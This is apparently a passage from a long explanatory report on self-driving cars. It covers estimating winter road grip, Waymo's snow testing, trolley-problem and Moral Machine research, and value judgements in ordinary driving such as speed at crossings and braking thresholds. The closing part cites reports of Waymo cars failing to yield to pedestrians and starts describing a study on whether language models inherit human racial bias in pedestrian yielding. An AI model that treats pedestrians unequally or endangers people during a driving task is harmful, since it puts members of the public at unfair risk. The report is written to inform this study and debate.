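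Their system takes about three seconds to report a change in grip. At 50 km/h the car covers 42 metres in that time, which is more than its braking distance on packed snow. The system can also only report on road that the wheels have already touched.

### Looking at the road ahead

Cameras can photograph the road surface before the car reaches it. In *Winter Road Surface Condition Recognition in Snowy Regions Based on Image-to-Image Translation*, Shigesawa, Yagi and colleagues (2025) used software to sort pictures taken from a car near Sapporo, in northern Japan, into six classes: dry, semi-wet, wet, slush, ice and snow. Changing light makes such sorting less accurate, so the software first redraws each picture as it would look in ordinary daylight and at night, then combines the classifications from four neural networks. It was right 82 per cent of the time by day, 80 per cent at night and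 78 per cent at dusk.

Ice was harder to detect at dusk. The F-score, which combines how much of the ice the software found with how often it was right when it reported ice, fell from 0.89 by day to 0.67 at dusk, although the dusk test had only 50 pictures of ice. Shigesawa and colleagues point out that mistaking ice for snow is more dangerous than the reverse, because the car may then overestimate the grip.

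Black ice is especially hard for cameras to detect because it is thin and transparent, and it tends to cause accidents early on winter mornings, when light is poor. *Radar-Based Road Surface Classification Using Range-Fast Fourier Transform Learning Models* explains that a thermal camera can't confirm ice either, because it measures only temperature and a cold road may not be frozen. The paper proposes radar instead, and reports 3,944 black-ice accidents in South Korea between 2019 and 2023, with 95 deaths. *A fuzzy system for detection of road slipperiness in Arctic snowy conditions* used lidar reflections, temperature and humidity measured at 25 places in Tromsø, in Arctic Norway, with a friction sensor for comparison.

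But even if the car recognised the surface perfectly, it would still not know μ. In one of Gustafsson's test series, the snow had a μ of 0.3 and the ice 0.35, so the ice was slightly less slippery. In another, a frozen highway measured about 0.4. A car needs four times the distance to brake on ice at 0.1 as on ice at 0.4, and the label "ice" covers both.

### Maps, weather and other cars

If one car skids, the next could receive a warning. This is the idea behind the friction maps of Gao and colleagues, which Ojala designed FrictionMap to supply. With a shared map, a car can learn how much grip a bend gives long before reaching it. But somebody still has to reach the limit of grip first, and careful drivers rarely do. The entries also go out of date when the sun comes out or a gritting lorry passes. The friction coefficient, μ, depends on both the tyre and the road, so a report from a car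 on new winter tyres may be too optimistic for one on worn summer tyres. A robotaxi company can reduce this problem by fitting the same tyres to all its cars.

Weather data can help predict ice on roads that no car has tested. Jang (2026), in *Preventing Black Ice Caused by Freezing Rain and Frost*, predicted black ice on rural Korean highways from atmospheric data alone, with an F-score of 0.99. The forecast is meant to show maintenance crews where to spread de-icing chemicals. A car could use it to avoid a road or slow down, but it doesn't give μ for the next bend.

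Roadside cameras are another source of information about road conditions. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) combines images from New York State's cameras with weather forecasts. It describes an earlier test on 1,000 of the state's images, in which off-the-shelf software recognised 95 per cent of the scenes without snow but only 75 per cent of those with snow.

Little of this research has been tested under the conditions that a robotaxi would face. In their review *Predictive Tires for Electric and Autonomous Vehicles*, Danci, Burnete and colleagues (2026) compared how 23 studies of tyre design, tyre sensors and friction estimation had checked their results, and found that none had used real roads with uncontrolled traffic. The recordings of Hariharan and colleagues, published after the review's search ended, come closer to those conditions, but their tests on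 complete, unseen drives did not produce error rates.

### Driving without knowing μ

Human drivers don't know the friction coefficient μ either. They slow down when the road looks bad, and a planner can do the same by assuming a low μ. Danci and colleagues note that without friction data, engineers have to set a car's controls conservatively, which reduces performance.

The extra travel time is easy to estimate. A 10 km ride at a steady 50 km/h takes 12 minutes. If the car has to keep its braking distance at 12 metres, the ride takes about 20 minutes on packed snow and 34 on ice. The car also has to leave a larger gap to the vehicle in front, which engineers can calculate with exact formulas. If it assumes ice on every cold morning, passengers will have a slower ride on many days when the road is merely cold. Assuming dry asphalt would be right most of the time, but the car would badly overestimate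 its grip when the road is slippery.

Hariharan and colleagues say that today's automatic emergency brakes assume dry asphalt to avoid false alarms. This assumption is easier to defend in a car with a driver, who can see the snow and slow down, than in a driverless car.

Slowing down also stops working when a hill is too steep for the grip available. Downhill, gravity pulls the car forward while the tyres hold it back, so the μ in the braking formula becomes roughly μ minus the gradient. On a slope of one in ten with a μ of 0.1, that difference is zero, so the car can't stop from any speed and the only safe choice is to stay off the hill.

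Companies can make that choice for a whole city. AJC's *Robotaxis are all over Atlanta* (2026) reports that before an ice storm there in January 2026, May Mobility, whose robotaxis carried a standby operator, said it would suspend service if needed. Waymo, whose cars had nobody at the wheel, said only that it would "adjust our operations accordingly". Officials had asked human drivers to stay off the roads too, so a pause would have been little evidence that the software drove worse than people. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo did so in May after its cars had driven onto flooded roads.

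### How far driverless cars have come in snow

Waymo said in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) that its software already coped with rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but still needed to improve in snow. By the time of the Atlanta storm, the company claimed "tens of thousands of miles" in snowy conditions. That is a small sample, given how many kinds of snow there are.

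Waymo tested in more places the following winter, but kept people in the cars. In March 2026 it released footage from six snowy locations. Hunt (2026) reports in *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* that Waymo's cars in Philadelphia were driving themselves with a driver aboard. Fish reports in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* that the cars in Denver also had humans in the driver's seat, and that the city had a warm, dry winter.

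Waymo's next vehicle, the Ojai, carries a new version of the software designed to handle snow better. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026) reports that the vehicle debuted in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix, so its first rides would not test the software in snow. In November 2026, as Waymo and Tesla prepared to bring robotaxis to Detroit, WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) described snow and ice there as a test still to come.

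Grip is only part of what makes winter difficult. Hughes (2026), in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?*, mentions that snow-covered objects are hard to detect and that sensors work less well in snow. The experts she cites think more training data and time can overcome these problems. Waymo told Hunt about charging batteries in the cold and finding places to drop passengers among snowbanks. None of this shows how much of the delay is due to grip, and the companies haven't published figures separating grip from perception.

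Measuring grip ahead of the car remains an unsolved problem, although engineers can specify exactly what they need. For example, they could require an estimate of μ over the next 100 metres, correct to within 0.05, and check it with a brake test. None of the methods described here has met that standard in ordinary traffic. Most driving doesn't require it, because a car on a dry road at city speed uses only a fraction of the available grip, and companies can handle the remaining cases with caution. In Atlanta, that might mean suspending service for a weekend. In Detroit or Toronto, where snow and ice return for months, a company that waits for clear roads would have to leave its passengers without a ride repeatedly every winter.

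## How strong is the case that life-and-death choices are the central problem?

The case that life-and-death choices are the central problem is based mostly on the trolley problem, a thought experiment from the 1960s, and on surveys that adapted it to cars. Engineers can measure how often a car fails to detect a pedestrian or misjudges a road's grip, but they have no comparable test for whether it chose the right person to hit.

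### From runaway trolleys to cars

In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a runaway tram whose driver can only steer from a track with five workers on it to a track with one. Most people think he should steer towards the one, but that a surgeon must not kill a healthy patient to provide organs for five dying ones, although the numbers are the same. Foot argued that the driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few people as possible. The surgeon, in her view, would be breaking a duty not to kill to meet a weaker duty to help.

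The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named this the trolley problem in 1976 and made it harder. Most people think a bystander may pull a switch to divert the trolley, but may not save the five by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) uses the name for the general question of why some people may kill a few to save more while others may not.

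In 1996, the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined something close to a self-driving car, an ambulance that somebody had to program in advance either to rush dying patients to hospital even if that meant running over pedestrians, or never to run anyone over. Patrick Lin wrote in 2015 that the trolley problem might now occur in the real world. By 2016, Noah Goodall, an early writer on the ethics of automated vehicles, was arguing for a move from trolley problems to managing risk.

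A car that will hit somebody whichever way it steers is in much the same position as Foot's driver. Applying the trolley problem to cars therefore mostly removes the puzzle about the switch and the footbridge, and leaves the question of whom to hit. Nyholm reports Kamm's complaint that many of the car cases no longer deal with the question the trolley cases were designed to investigate.

### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

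Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys on this question between June and November 2015. Each survey had between 182 and 451 participants, all US residents who were paid 25 cents to take part.

In the first survey, 76 per cent of respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When asked how cars should be programmed, respondents gave a median answer of 85 on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). But only 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice when it would save just one pedestrian.

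The third survey asked people to imagine riding with a family member and rate how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The program that killed its passenger to save ten pedestrians received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as one that participants would buy themselves.

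Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each person is tempted not to. Governments often solve such dilemmas by law, for example by requiring vaccinations for schoolchildren. But the people surveyed didn't want a law here, and their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without one and 21 with one. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, a law meant to save lives in rare dilemmas could therefore delay their adoption and cause more deaths than it prevents.

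These survey answers are about an imaginary purchase. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the answers reflected early public feeling about a new issue and might not last. More than ten years later, no self-driving car is on the market yet, as Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), an article on a French motoring site, points out. Driverless cars mostly reach the public as robotaxis, whose passengers don't choose the software. Passengers could still refuse to get in, but the surveys didn't ask about that.

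One carmaker did run into the conflict. At the 2016 Paris motor show, Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes said that the company's self-driving cars would put the people inside first. He reasoned that if you know for sure you can save one person, you should save that one. His remarks caused an outcry, although the surveys suggested they would please buyers, and he later said they had been taken out of context. The blog post *Yikes* defended him, arguing that a car has much better information about its own passengers than about anyone outside.

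### What the Moral Machine found

The 2015 surveys varied only a few factors at a time, while the Moral Machine, the online experiment that collected almost 40 million decisions, varied nine. Visitors saw two pictures of an unavoidable accident and clicked on the outcome they preferred (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018, *The Moral Machine experiment*). In one example, a car's brakes have suddenly failed. If the car goes straight on, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

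Each session had 13 such dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other 12 tested six preferences twice each: for humans over pets, for more lives over fewer, and for particular ages, sexes, levels of fitness and social status. The software also randomly varied whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would die if the car did nothing. This let the researchers estimate the effect of each factor separately. By their count, more than 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories took part.

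The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old. Since one of the two groups always survives, people chose the young roughly three times in four. They also favoured women, athletes and executives, though less strongly.

The countries fell into three broad groups. The Western group included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern group included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern group included Latin America and France. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern group and stronger in the Southern one. People in countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and people in countries with more economic inequality gave more weight to social status.

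*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) takes the following scores for four countries from the experiment's website:

| Preference | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Sparing the young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Sparing people of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

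The website gives 0 to the country with the weakest preference among the 117 it ranks and 1 to the country with the strongest. Japan's zero therefore doesn't mean that people there were indifferent to the number of deaths. The scores show which countries differ, but they exaggerate how far apart those countries are.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were self-selected and probably closer to internet users interested in driverless cars than to the general population. They say that policymakers should not treat the results as the final word on what society wants. Still, the experiment is good evidence that people in different places rank victims differently, which supports the claim that ethics is hard to agree on. It can't show that a choice between victims is hard to build into a car, or that cars will often face one.

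### Would people rather have equal treatment?

In each Moral Machine dilemma, visitors had to choose one of two outcomes and could not choose to treat both groups equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this design produced the apparent wish to treat people unequally. When they asked about the preferences directly and added the option of treating both groups the same, people preferred cars that ignore gender, age and social status, according to UNC Endeavors' *Machine Morality*.

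Awad and colleagues replied that the Moral Machine website had offered something similar. After a session, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine factors, for example between a baby and an elderly person, and leave it in the middle if they wanted equal treatment. The team had collected these answers but did not analyse them in the 2018 paper.

The two methods probably measure different things. A person may want cars to ignore age but still click to save the girl when shown a girl and an old man and told that one must die. The direct question seems closer to what engineers face, because they write the rule in advance, for everyone. If Bigman and Gray are right, people agree more about that rule than the Moral Machine suggests, at least on personal characteristics.

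But equal treatment doesn't determine which way the car should steer. It could choose at random, stay in its lane or save the larger group, all without considering age or status. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), a study of how groups reason with an AI teammate, interprets "treat equally" as choosing at random, but some people who pick that option may mean something else.

Other researchers have tested how far such answers depend on the method. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven studies designed to replicate the Moral Machine in the United States and Denmark, with more than 12,000 decisions. The studies varied the perspective people took and how they made their decisions. Some newer work reuses the original answers. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) generates 10,000 dilemmas and measures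 how far AI models' choices differ from the human average in the 2018 experiment. A good score means that a model's choices are close to the average for people who visited a website between 2016 and 2018, which is not evidence that those people's preferences were right or are still the same.

### How rare are real dilemmas?

The most common objection is that life-and-death choices almost never arise on the road. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* lists three conditions for such a choice. The driver must notice the coming collision early enough to consider other paths, the only other path must also lead to a fatal collision, and the driver must still have time to take it. The first and third conditions require time, but a driver with time can usually brake or find a safe path.

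Nobody has good figures on how often drivers have to choose who lives and who dies. *Yikes* guessed that such cases are "probably hundreds of billions of miles" apart, and reasoned that if a driver had deliberately run down one person to save another, newspapers would have reported it. Awad and colleagues reply that the frequency is extremely hard to estimate, because drivers who die can't report a dilemma and survivors may not have realised they were in one.

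Supporters of the dilemma argument, such as Bonnefon and colleagues, also point out that even unlikely events are bound to occur with millions of self-driving cars on the road. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so if there were one dilemma every 300 billion miles, and self-driving cars met them as often as people do, the country would have about ten a year. But a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis, each driving 60,000 miles a year, would meet one about every 1,250 years.

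Ten cases a year is few compared with the roughly 40,200 people who died on US roads in 2016, which is why *Yikes* argued against delaying the cars to work on dilemmas. Even one dilemma for every 1,000 deaths, far more than the blog's own guess implies, would mean about 40 a year. If self-driving cars halved the number of deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 20,000 more deaths. If better choices saved one extra person in each dilemma, it would take about 500 years to make up for that. The calculation only matters if working on dilemmas would delay the cars, and a large company could perhaps do both at once.

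Some engineers go further and say that self-driving cars will never face a dilemma. David Twohig, who used to run a future vehicles department at Waymo, said in an interview quoted by Caradisiac in 2026 that journalists and philosophers discuss the trolley problem but engineers don't. In his view, a self-driving car must never end up in such a situation, because its designers have programmed it never to react too late. According to the article, Volvo Autonomous Solutions takes a similar position. Caradisiac's writer sounds unconvinced.

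Twohig describes a design goal, not a guarantee. If a child runs out from behind a van five metres ahead of a car doing 40 km/h, the car will hit her even if it reacts instantly, because it needs about eight metres to stop. It could avoid this only by passing every parked van much more slowly. An unavoidable collision like this is a dilemma only if the car could take a second path that would save the child but kill someone else.

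The rarity of these dilemmas therefore weakens the narrow claim but doesn't fully refute it. If "hardest" means the task that most often causes crashes, dilemmas are a very poor candidate. But as Bonnefon and colleagues argue, the software needs some rule for these situations even if they never arise, though this doesn't show how hard the rule is to write.

### Why braking is usually the answer

According to Nyholm, the philosopher Rebecca Davnall argues that if the car is working normally and somebody is within its braking distance, the safest response is always to brake hard and not to swerve. Braking reduces the speed of the collision, while swerving uses grip that the brakes need.

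This argument is strongest in cities. At 40 km/h on dry asphalt, a car braking or swerving as hard as its grip allows needs about as much distance to stop as to move two metres sideways. So if it is too late to stop, it is generally also too late to swerve. At 100 km/h, the car needs about 49 metres to stop but only about 20 to move two metres sideways, so swerving could save somebody 30 metres ahead when braking can't. The argument therefore doesn't always hold on fast roads. Even there, the car faces a dilemma only if there is also a person in the next lane, because it can swerve into an empty lane without sacrificing anyone.

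The Moral Machine's example ruled out this answer by making the brakes fail. *Yikes* replied that this will never happen to a self-driving car, because the designs have two independent braking systems and the car tests them every time it slows down. "Never" is again too strong, but the dilemma would arise only if both systems failed while the steering still worked, just as people were blocking every path.

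There are also practical reasons to stay in the lane. Driving onto a pavement is illegal, and *Yikes* doubts that any company would program a car to do it in order to hit someone. Developers also spend little time testing how their cars drive on pavements or in oncoming traffic, so a swerve would take the car into places where its software is least reliable.

Programming a car to always brake in its lane is still a moral choice. It protects people on the pavement but leaves whoever is in front of the car, including a person crossing legally, exposed to any danger that braking doesn't remove. The programmers can't plead panic, as a human driver could. Lin has argued that they have time to make the right decision and so bear more responsibility for a bad outcome.

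This reply is correct, but it doesn't support the narrow claim. A rule can be a moral choice and still be easy to write. "Brake as hard as possible and stay in the lane unless another path is clear" is far easier to write than software that recognises half-dismantled roadworks. People may object to the rule, and carrying it out still depends on perception and tyre grip. But if the rule is acceptable in most cases, choosing victims is not the hardest thing to build.

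### What the car would have to know

To follow the preferences people expressed in the Moral Machine, a car would have to recognise children, old people, executives and homeless people, and know who would die on each path. Awad and colleagues assumed that their imaginary car knew all this with certainty, which they acknowledge is technologically unrealistic.

Real perception software has no such certainty, and much of this information is useless for ordinary driving. *Yikes* noted in 2016 that a car has to avoid pedestrians whether there are two or three, so an exact count is of little use. Counting the people inside another car, or telling a short adult from a child, is even less useful. A company that wanted its cars to choose between victims would have to develop new abilities for that purpose alone. Sensors have improved since then, but they still can't detect a stranger's income.

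A post in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, goes further, arguing that a car able to recognise everyone and predict exactly who would die would do better to use that ability to slow down earlier and hit nobody. The post adds that when a self-driving car is about to crash, the main failure probably happened several seconds before. The imaginary pedestrians also stand still, although real ones often jump out of the way.

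Roff raised a further difficulty for cars that learn from examples. Engineers would have to train such a car on hundreds or thousands of dilemmas and tell it which choice was right in each. They couldn't work out the right choices from the mathematics, or from a survey, since surveys record what people think and people may be wrong.

These objections defeat the best-known form of the narrow claim, in which software ranks victims by age or status. The car doesn't have the knowledge this would require, and if it did, there would be better uses for that knowledge. The objections are less damaging to a preference for hitting fewer people, because a car can often tell one pedestrian from a crowd. But even that preference changes when the outcomes are uncertain.

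### From certain deaths to risk and blame

Nyholm and his colleague Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that the trolley problem differs from real crashes in two important ways. In the trolley problem, everyone knows what each choice will lead to, while the people who program cars have to work with probabilities. Philosophy teachers also tell students to ignore the question of who would go to prison, which nobody can ignore after a real crash.

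An invented example shows how much the first difference matters. A car can brake in its lane towards two pedestrians or swerve towards one. If it brakes, it has a 30 per cent chance of hitting each of the two, at a speed that kills one person in ten, which gives 0.06 expected deaths. If it swerves, it can't brake as hard, so it has a 50 per cent chance of hitting the one pedestrian, at a speed that kills one person in five, which gives 0.1 expected deaths. A car programmed to steer towards the smaller group would therefore take the more dangerous path.

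Blame complicates the choice further. Antti Kauppinen argues that it can be fair for a person whose recklessness caused the danger to bear more of the risk. Kamm makes almost the same point, and notes that the people on the trolley tracks are all equally innocent. On this view, it can be fair for a cyclist who has just ridden through a red light to bear more risk than a pedestrian waiting on the pavement, even if the car would injure both equally.

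Some critics would take the question away from moral philosophers. Johannes Himmelreich prefers to study everyday situations, such as a pedestrian crossing, and thinks people will disagree so much that they need a political solution. Filippo Santoni de Sio would start from the legal doctrine of necessity, which courts apply to emergencies. John Harris objects to basing decisions about life and death on people's gut reactions to cartoons, and wants slow legal and moral deliberation instead.

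These arguments replace the choice between victims with questions about how much risk to impose on whom, and who gets to decide. Unlike the objections about braking and knowledge, they don't make the ethical problem smaller. They weaken the claim that life-and-death choices are the central problem but, if anything, strengthen the claim that ethical judgement is the hardest one.

### Can unrealistic cases still be useful?

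Geoff Keeling defends the dilemmas by comparing them to the ideal gas law. The law describes a gas that doesn't exist, but physicists still learn from it. In the same way, he argues, an imaginary crash can help us work out our priorities, even if no car ever faces it. Lin similarly says that the trolley problem isolates the questions of whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die.

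Comparing dilemmas to experiments is a good answer to the complaint that dilemmas are unrealistic, because researchers also remove everything from an experiment except the factor they want to study. But physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal gas law, while someone has to argue separately that a moral principle still holds when the outcomes are uncertain and one of the people involved is to blame.

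Some principles for these dilemmas are easier to turn into instructions for a car than others. "Save more people" can become "reduce the expected number of deaths", which a planner can at least approximate. "Save the young" needs information that the car may not have, and the German government's ethics commission rejected distinctions by age. The dilemmas can also reveal a disagreement that designers would otherwise overlook, such as whether passengers should count for more than pedestrians. That question comes up whenever a car decides how much room to leave a cyclist.

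The researchers who run such studies often claim no more than this. *How does the method change what we measure?*, which compared virtual reality with written surveys, says the purpose is to inform the debate, not to provide a blueprint for cars. Despite his earlier criticism, Nyholm also thinks the comparison with trolleys is worth keeping as one method among several. He argues that working out where the comparison fails at the very least shows what matters in real crashes.

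Keeling's defence supports only the claim that dilemmas are useful for thinking about the values that should guide a car. It doesn't follow that dilemmas are the main problem the car's engineers have to solve, since an idealised case can be useful even if it rarely occurs.

### Could one rare crash destroy public trust?

The best remaining argument for taking dilemmas seriously is that they could turn the public against self-driving cars. Bonnefon and colleagues expected such cases to affect public opinion disproportionately because they are so emotional. Awad and colleagues predicted a strong backlash on the day a self-driving car sacrifices children. If that backlash kept safer cars off the road, it could lead to many more deaths than the crash itself.

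The Mercedes episode gives this some support, since a few sentences about an imaginary crash caused an outcry. But *Yikes* noted with surprise that Tesla's share price rose for two months after the first deaths involving Autopilot. Investors aren't the general public, and those cars had drivers who were supposed to be watching the road, so neither example is strong evidence of how people would react to a driverless car that chose its victim.

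Crashes that involved no ethical dilemma have already damaged trust in self-driving cars. Uber suspended testing in Tempe, Arizona, after its test car killed Elaine Herzberg there in 2018. After one of its cars hit a bus in 2016, Google promised to make them better at predicting what buses would do, and Tesla promised to improve its detection of white lorries after a fatal Autopilot crash that year. A company worried about public trust would have good reason to prepare an answer about dilemmas, but a more urgent reason to fix its perception and prediction software.

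## Where do value judgements enter ordinary driving?

Critics of the trolley problem usually accept that driving involves ethics. In *Steps Towards Real-World Ethics for Self-Driving Cars*, Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione argue that the trolley problem hides much bigger ethical challenges in how companies design and operate the cars.

### How fast should a car approach a crossing?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich recalls in The Conversation that when he joined the engineers at Stanford's Center for Automotive Research, the lab meetings dealt with how a self-driving car should approach a pedestrian crossing, a question he had thought was easy. He had expected to discuss whose life a car should save.

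Suppose a bus shelter hides the pavement beside the crossing, and a woman steps out from behind it when the car is ten metres away. The car takes half a second to react, then brakes as hard as it can on dry asphalt. From 30 km/h, it stops in less than nine metres. From 40 km/h, it hits her at about 26 km/h, and from 50 km/h, at about 43 km/h. Driving the last 50 metres at 30 km/h instead of 40 adds a second and a half to the passengers' trip, or perhaps two seconds with the extra slowing down and speeding up.

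The people in the cars behind also lose about two seconds, and if the car slows sharply, one of them may drive into it. Even 30 km/h is too fast if the woman steps out when the car is five metres away, but The Conversation points out that walking pace would be far too slow to get anywhere. Physics can be used to calculate the stopping distance at each speed, but how much risk to a pedestrian is acceptable to save the passengers two seconds is a value judgement.

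Human drivers each make this trade in their own way, mostly without thinking about it. A company makes it once for all its cars, so "Algorithms become policy," as The Conversation puts it. Waymo gives roughly 500,000 paid rides a week, according to CarPro's *Wacky Waymo Adventures* (2026). If each ride passed ten crossings like this one, the fleet would make 260 million approaches a year. If someone stepped out at the critical moment once in every 100 million approaches, cars approaching at 40 km/h would hit two or three people a year. Approaching at 30 km/h instead would add about 144,000 hours a year to passengers' journeys.

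Somebody who drives past 20 such crossings a day for 50 years makes only 365,000 approaches, so almost all drivers could go too fast all their lives without finding out. A company with millions of rides can estimate how many people its cars will injure at each speed, so it chooses the speed knowingly. Small changes in how every car accelerates, corners and brakes can also add up to a large effect on energy use and pollution.

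### How sure must the car be before it brakes?

A car also has to decide when to brake for something that may or may not be a person. Let p be the probability that it is a person, H the harm of hitting a person, and F the harm of braking for nothing. If the car carries on, the expected harm is pH. If it brakes, the expected harm is (1 − p)F, assuming that braking always prevents the collision. The car should brake when pH is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

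p > F/(F + H)

If hitting a person is 100 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent. The sensors and perception software supply p, but somebody has to choose how much worse hitting a person is than braking for nothing.

In the invented test with 1,000 pedestrians and 100,000 harmless objects, lowering the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 meant the software missed 16 fewer pedestrians but raised 4,600 more false alarms, about 288 for each extra pedestrian it found. If each alarm makes the car brake, an engineer who thinks hitting a person is 100 times as bad as braking for nothing should keep the threshold at 0.5, while one who thinks it is 1,000 times as bad should lower it to 0.2. Setting the threshold commits engineers to a range for this ratio, even if they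 have never thought about it.

The example also shows that a detection score isn't the same as p. Of the 4,616 objects that scored between 0.2 and 0.5, only 16 (0.35 per cent) were pedestrians. Engineers have to convert scores into probabilities before using the formula.

F, the harm done by needless braking, also depends on the situation. On an empty road, needless braking is a minor annoyance, but it could kill a motorcyclist who is following closely. If the motorcyclist's presence makes needless braking ten times as harmful, the threshold for braking rises from a 0.1 to a 1 per cent chance that a pedestrian is there. The car then accepts a higher risk of hitting a pedestrian to protect the rider.

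The threshold also depends on the assumption that braking always works. If braking prevented only half the harm, the threshold at a ratio of 100 would rise to about 2 per cent, and the car would be slower to brake for people it is less able to save. This follows from minimising expected harm, but many people would probably object to it.

### Passing cyclists and taking gaps

Overtaking a cyclist involves a similar trade-off. Suppose a lorry is coming the other way, and the car would have two metres to spare between the cyclist and the lorry. If it leaves the cyclist a metre and a half, it passes within half a metre of the lorry. Splitting the space equally wouldn't make the risks equal, because the cyclist has no protection and may swerve round a pothole, while the lorry will probably stay on course but could kill the car's passengers if it doesn't. The car can avoid both dangers by waiting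 behind the cyclist, but that delays its passengers and everyone behind them. A legal minimum passing distance rules out the worst choices, but the designers still have to decide how much more room to leave and how long to wait.

Designers must decide how assertive a self-driving car should be at junctions. If it accepts short gaps when turning across oncoming traffic, other drivers will sometimes have to brake for it. If it waits for long gaps, a queue builds up, and an impatient driver may pull out around it. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends say that accident scenarios have overshadowed other ethical challenges, including how the cars should interact with human drivers.

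Pedestrians also respond to how the car drives. If they learn that it always stops, they can step out whenever they like, which is good for them but could make rides very slow in a busy city centre. A car that keeps rolling forward gets through faster because people aren't sure it will stop.

Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post filmed more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to yield to him within a week at a marked crossing in San Francisco (Ionescu, *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, 2024; Pixel Envy, *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*). A CNN investigation reviewed records and videos of hundreds of alleged incidents, some involving failures to yield to pedestrians (SFist, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, 2026).

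Yet Waymo's cars have 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the IIHS, an American road-safety institute. The two findings are compatible, because a car that drives past a waiting pedestrian without hitting him doesn't appear in crash statistics. It is hard to tell from a video whether the car failed to detect Fowler, predicted that he would wait, or was programmed to accept the gap, and only the last would be a value judgement.

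### Whom do human drivers stop for?

Drivers in Portland kept black pedestrians waiting about a third longer than white ones, a habit that a network trained on their driving could copy. *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2015) reports an experiment in which three black and three white men took turns at a marked crossing without traffic lights, while observers counted the cars that passed before one stopped. The experiment was small, with 88 crossing attempts and 173 drivers on one street.

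A follow-up study described in TREC's *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* added women and again found that the first car was more likely to stop for white pedestrians. When drivers stopped for black pedestrians, they more often stopped past the stop line, closer to the person crossing. Kimberly Kahn, who led the research, thinks such biases are most likely to affect drivers when stopping seems optional.

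The racial gap in how often drivers yield to pedestrians varies by place. In Milwaukee, drivers were only 2 per cent more likely to yield to white pedestrians than to black ones, according to Streetsblog SF's *Most Milwaukee Drivers Don't Yield to Pedestrians at Crosswalks* (2018). The speed limit mattered more, with drivers 6 per cent more likely to yield at 25 mph limits than at 30 mph ones. Denning, in *The Role of Race—and Brain Science—in Pedestrian Fatalities*, describes a study of crossings in a high-income and a low-income area that found no significant racial difference at the low-income one.

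The most detailed of these studies, *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors* by Haddad, Podnar and colleagues, used more than 1,000 hours of video from two junctions in Austin, Texas. In 2,767 encounters where the law required the driver to yield, drivers failed to do so in 368, or 13.3 per cent. With other factors accounted for, including whether the pedestrian was crossing illegally, drivers were 22 per cent more likely to fail to yield to black or brown pedestrians than to white ones. They were 85 per cent more likely to fail to yield to people who looked over 40 than to younger people, and 113 per cent more likely to fail to yield to people who showed signs of being homeless than to everyone else.

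Beliveau, Haddad and colleagues give the unadjusted rates in a poster on the same study. Drivers failed to yield to 12.1 per cent of white pedestrians, 16.2 per cent of black pedestrians and 39.7 per cent of those who looked homeless. The analysts judged race and homelessness from video, and only 275 people in the whole sample looked homeless, so the last figure is much less certain than the others.

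Correcting this bias doesn't require a difficult moral theory. A rule that the car must stop for anyone waiting at a marked crossing treats everyone equally, and the car doesn't need to know anyone's age or skin tone to follow it. The difficulty is making sure a trained network follows the rule.

### Do AI models treat pedestrians equally?

Some researchers want to use general-purpose AI models to make driving decisions because these models have absorbed a lot of common-sense knowledge. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models had also absorbed human biases. They took 3,157 written descriptions of real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, made copies that differed only in the description of the pedestrian, and asked four language models whether the car should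 stop.

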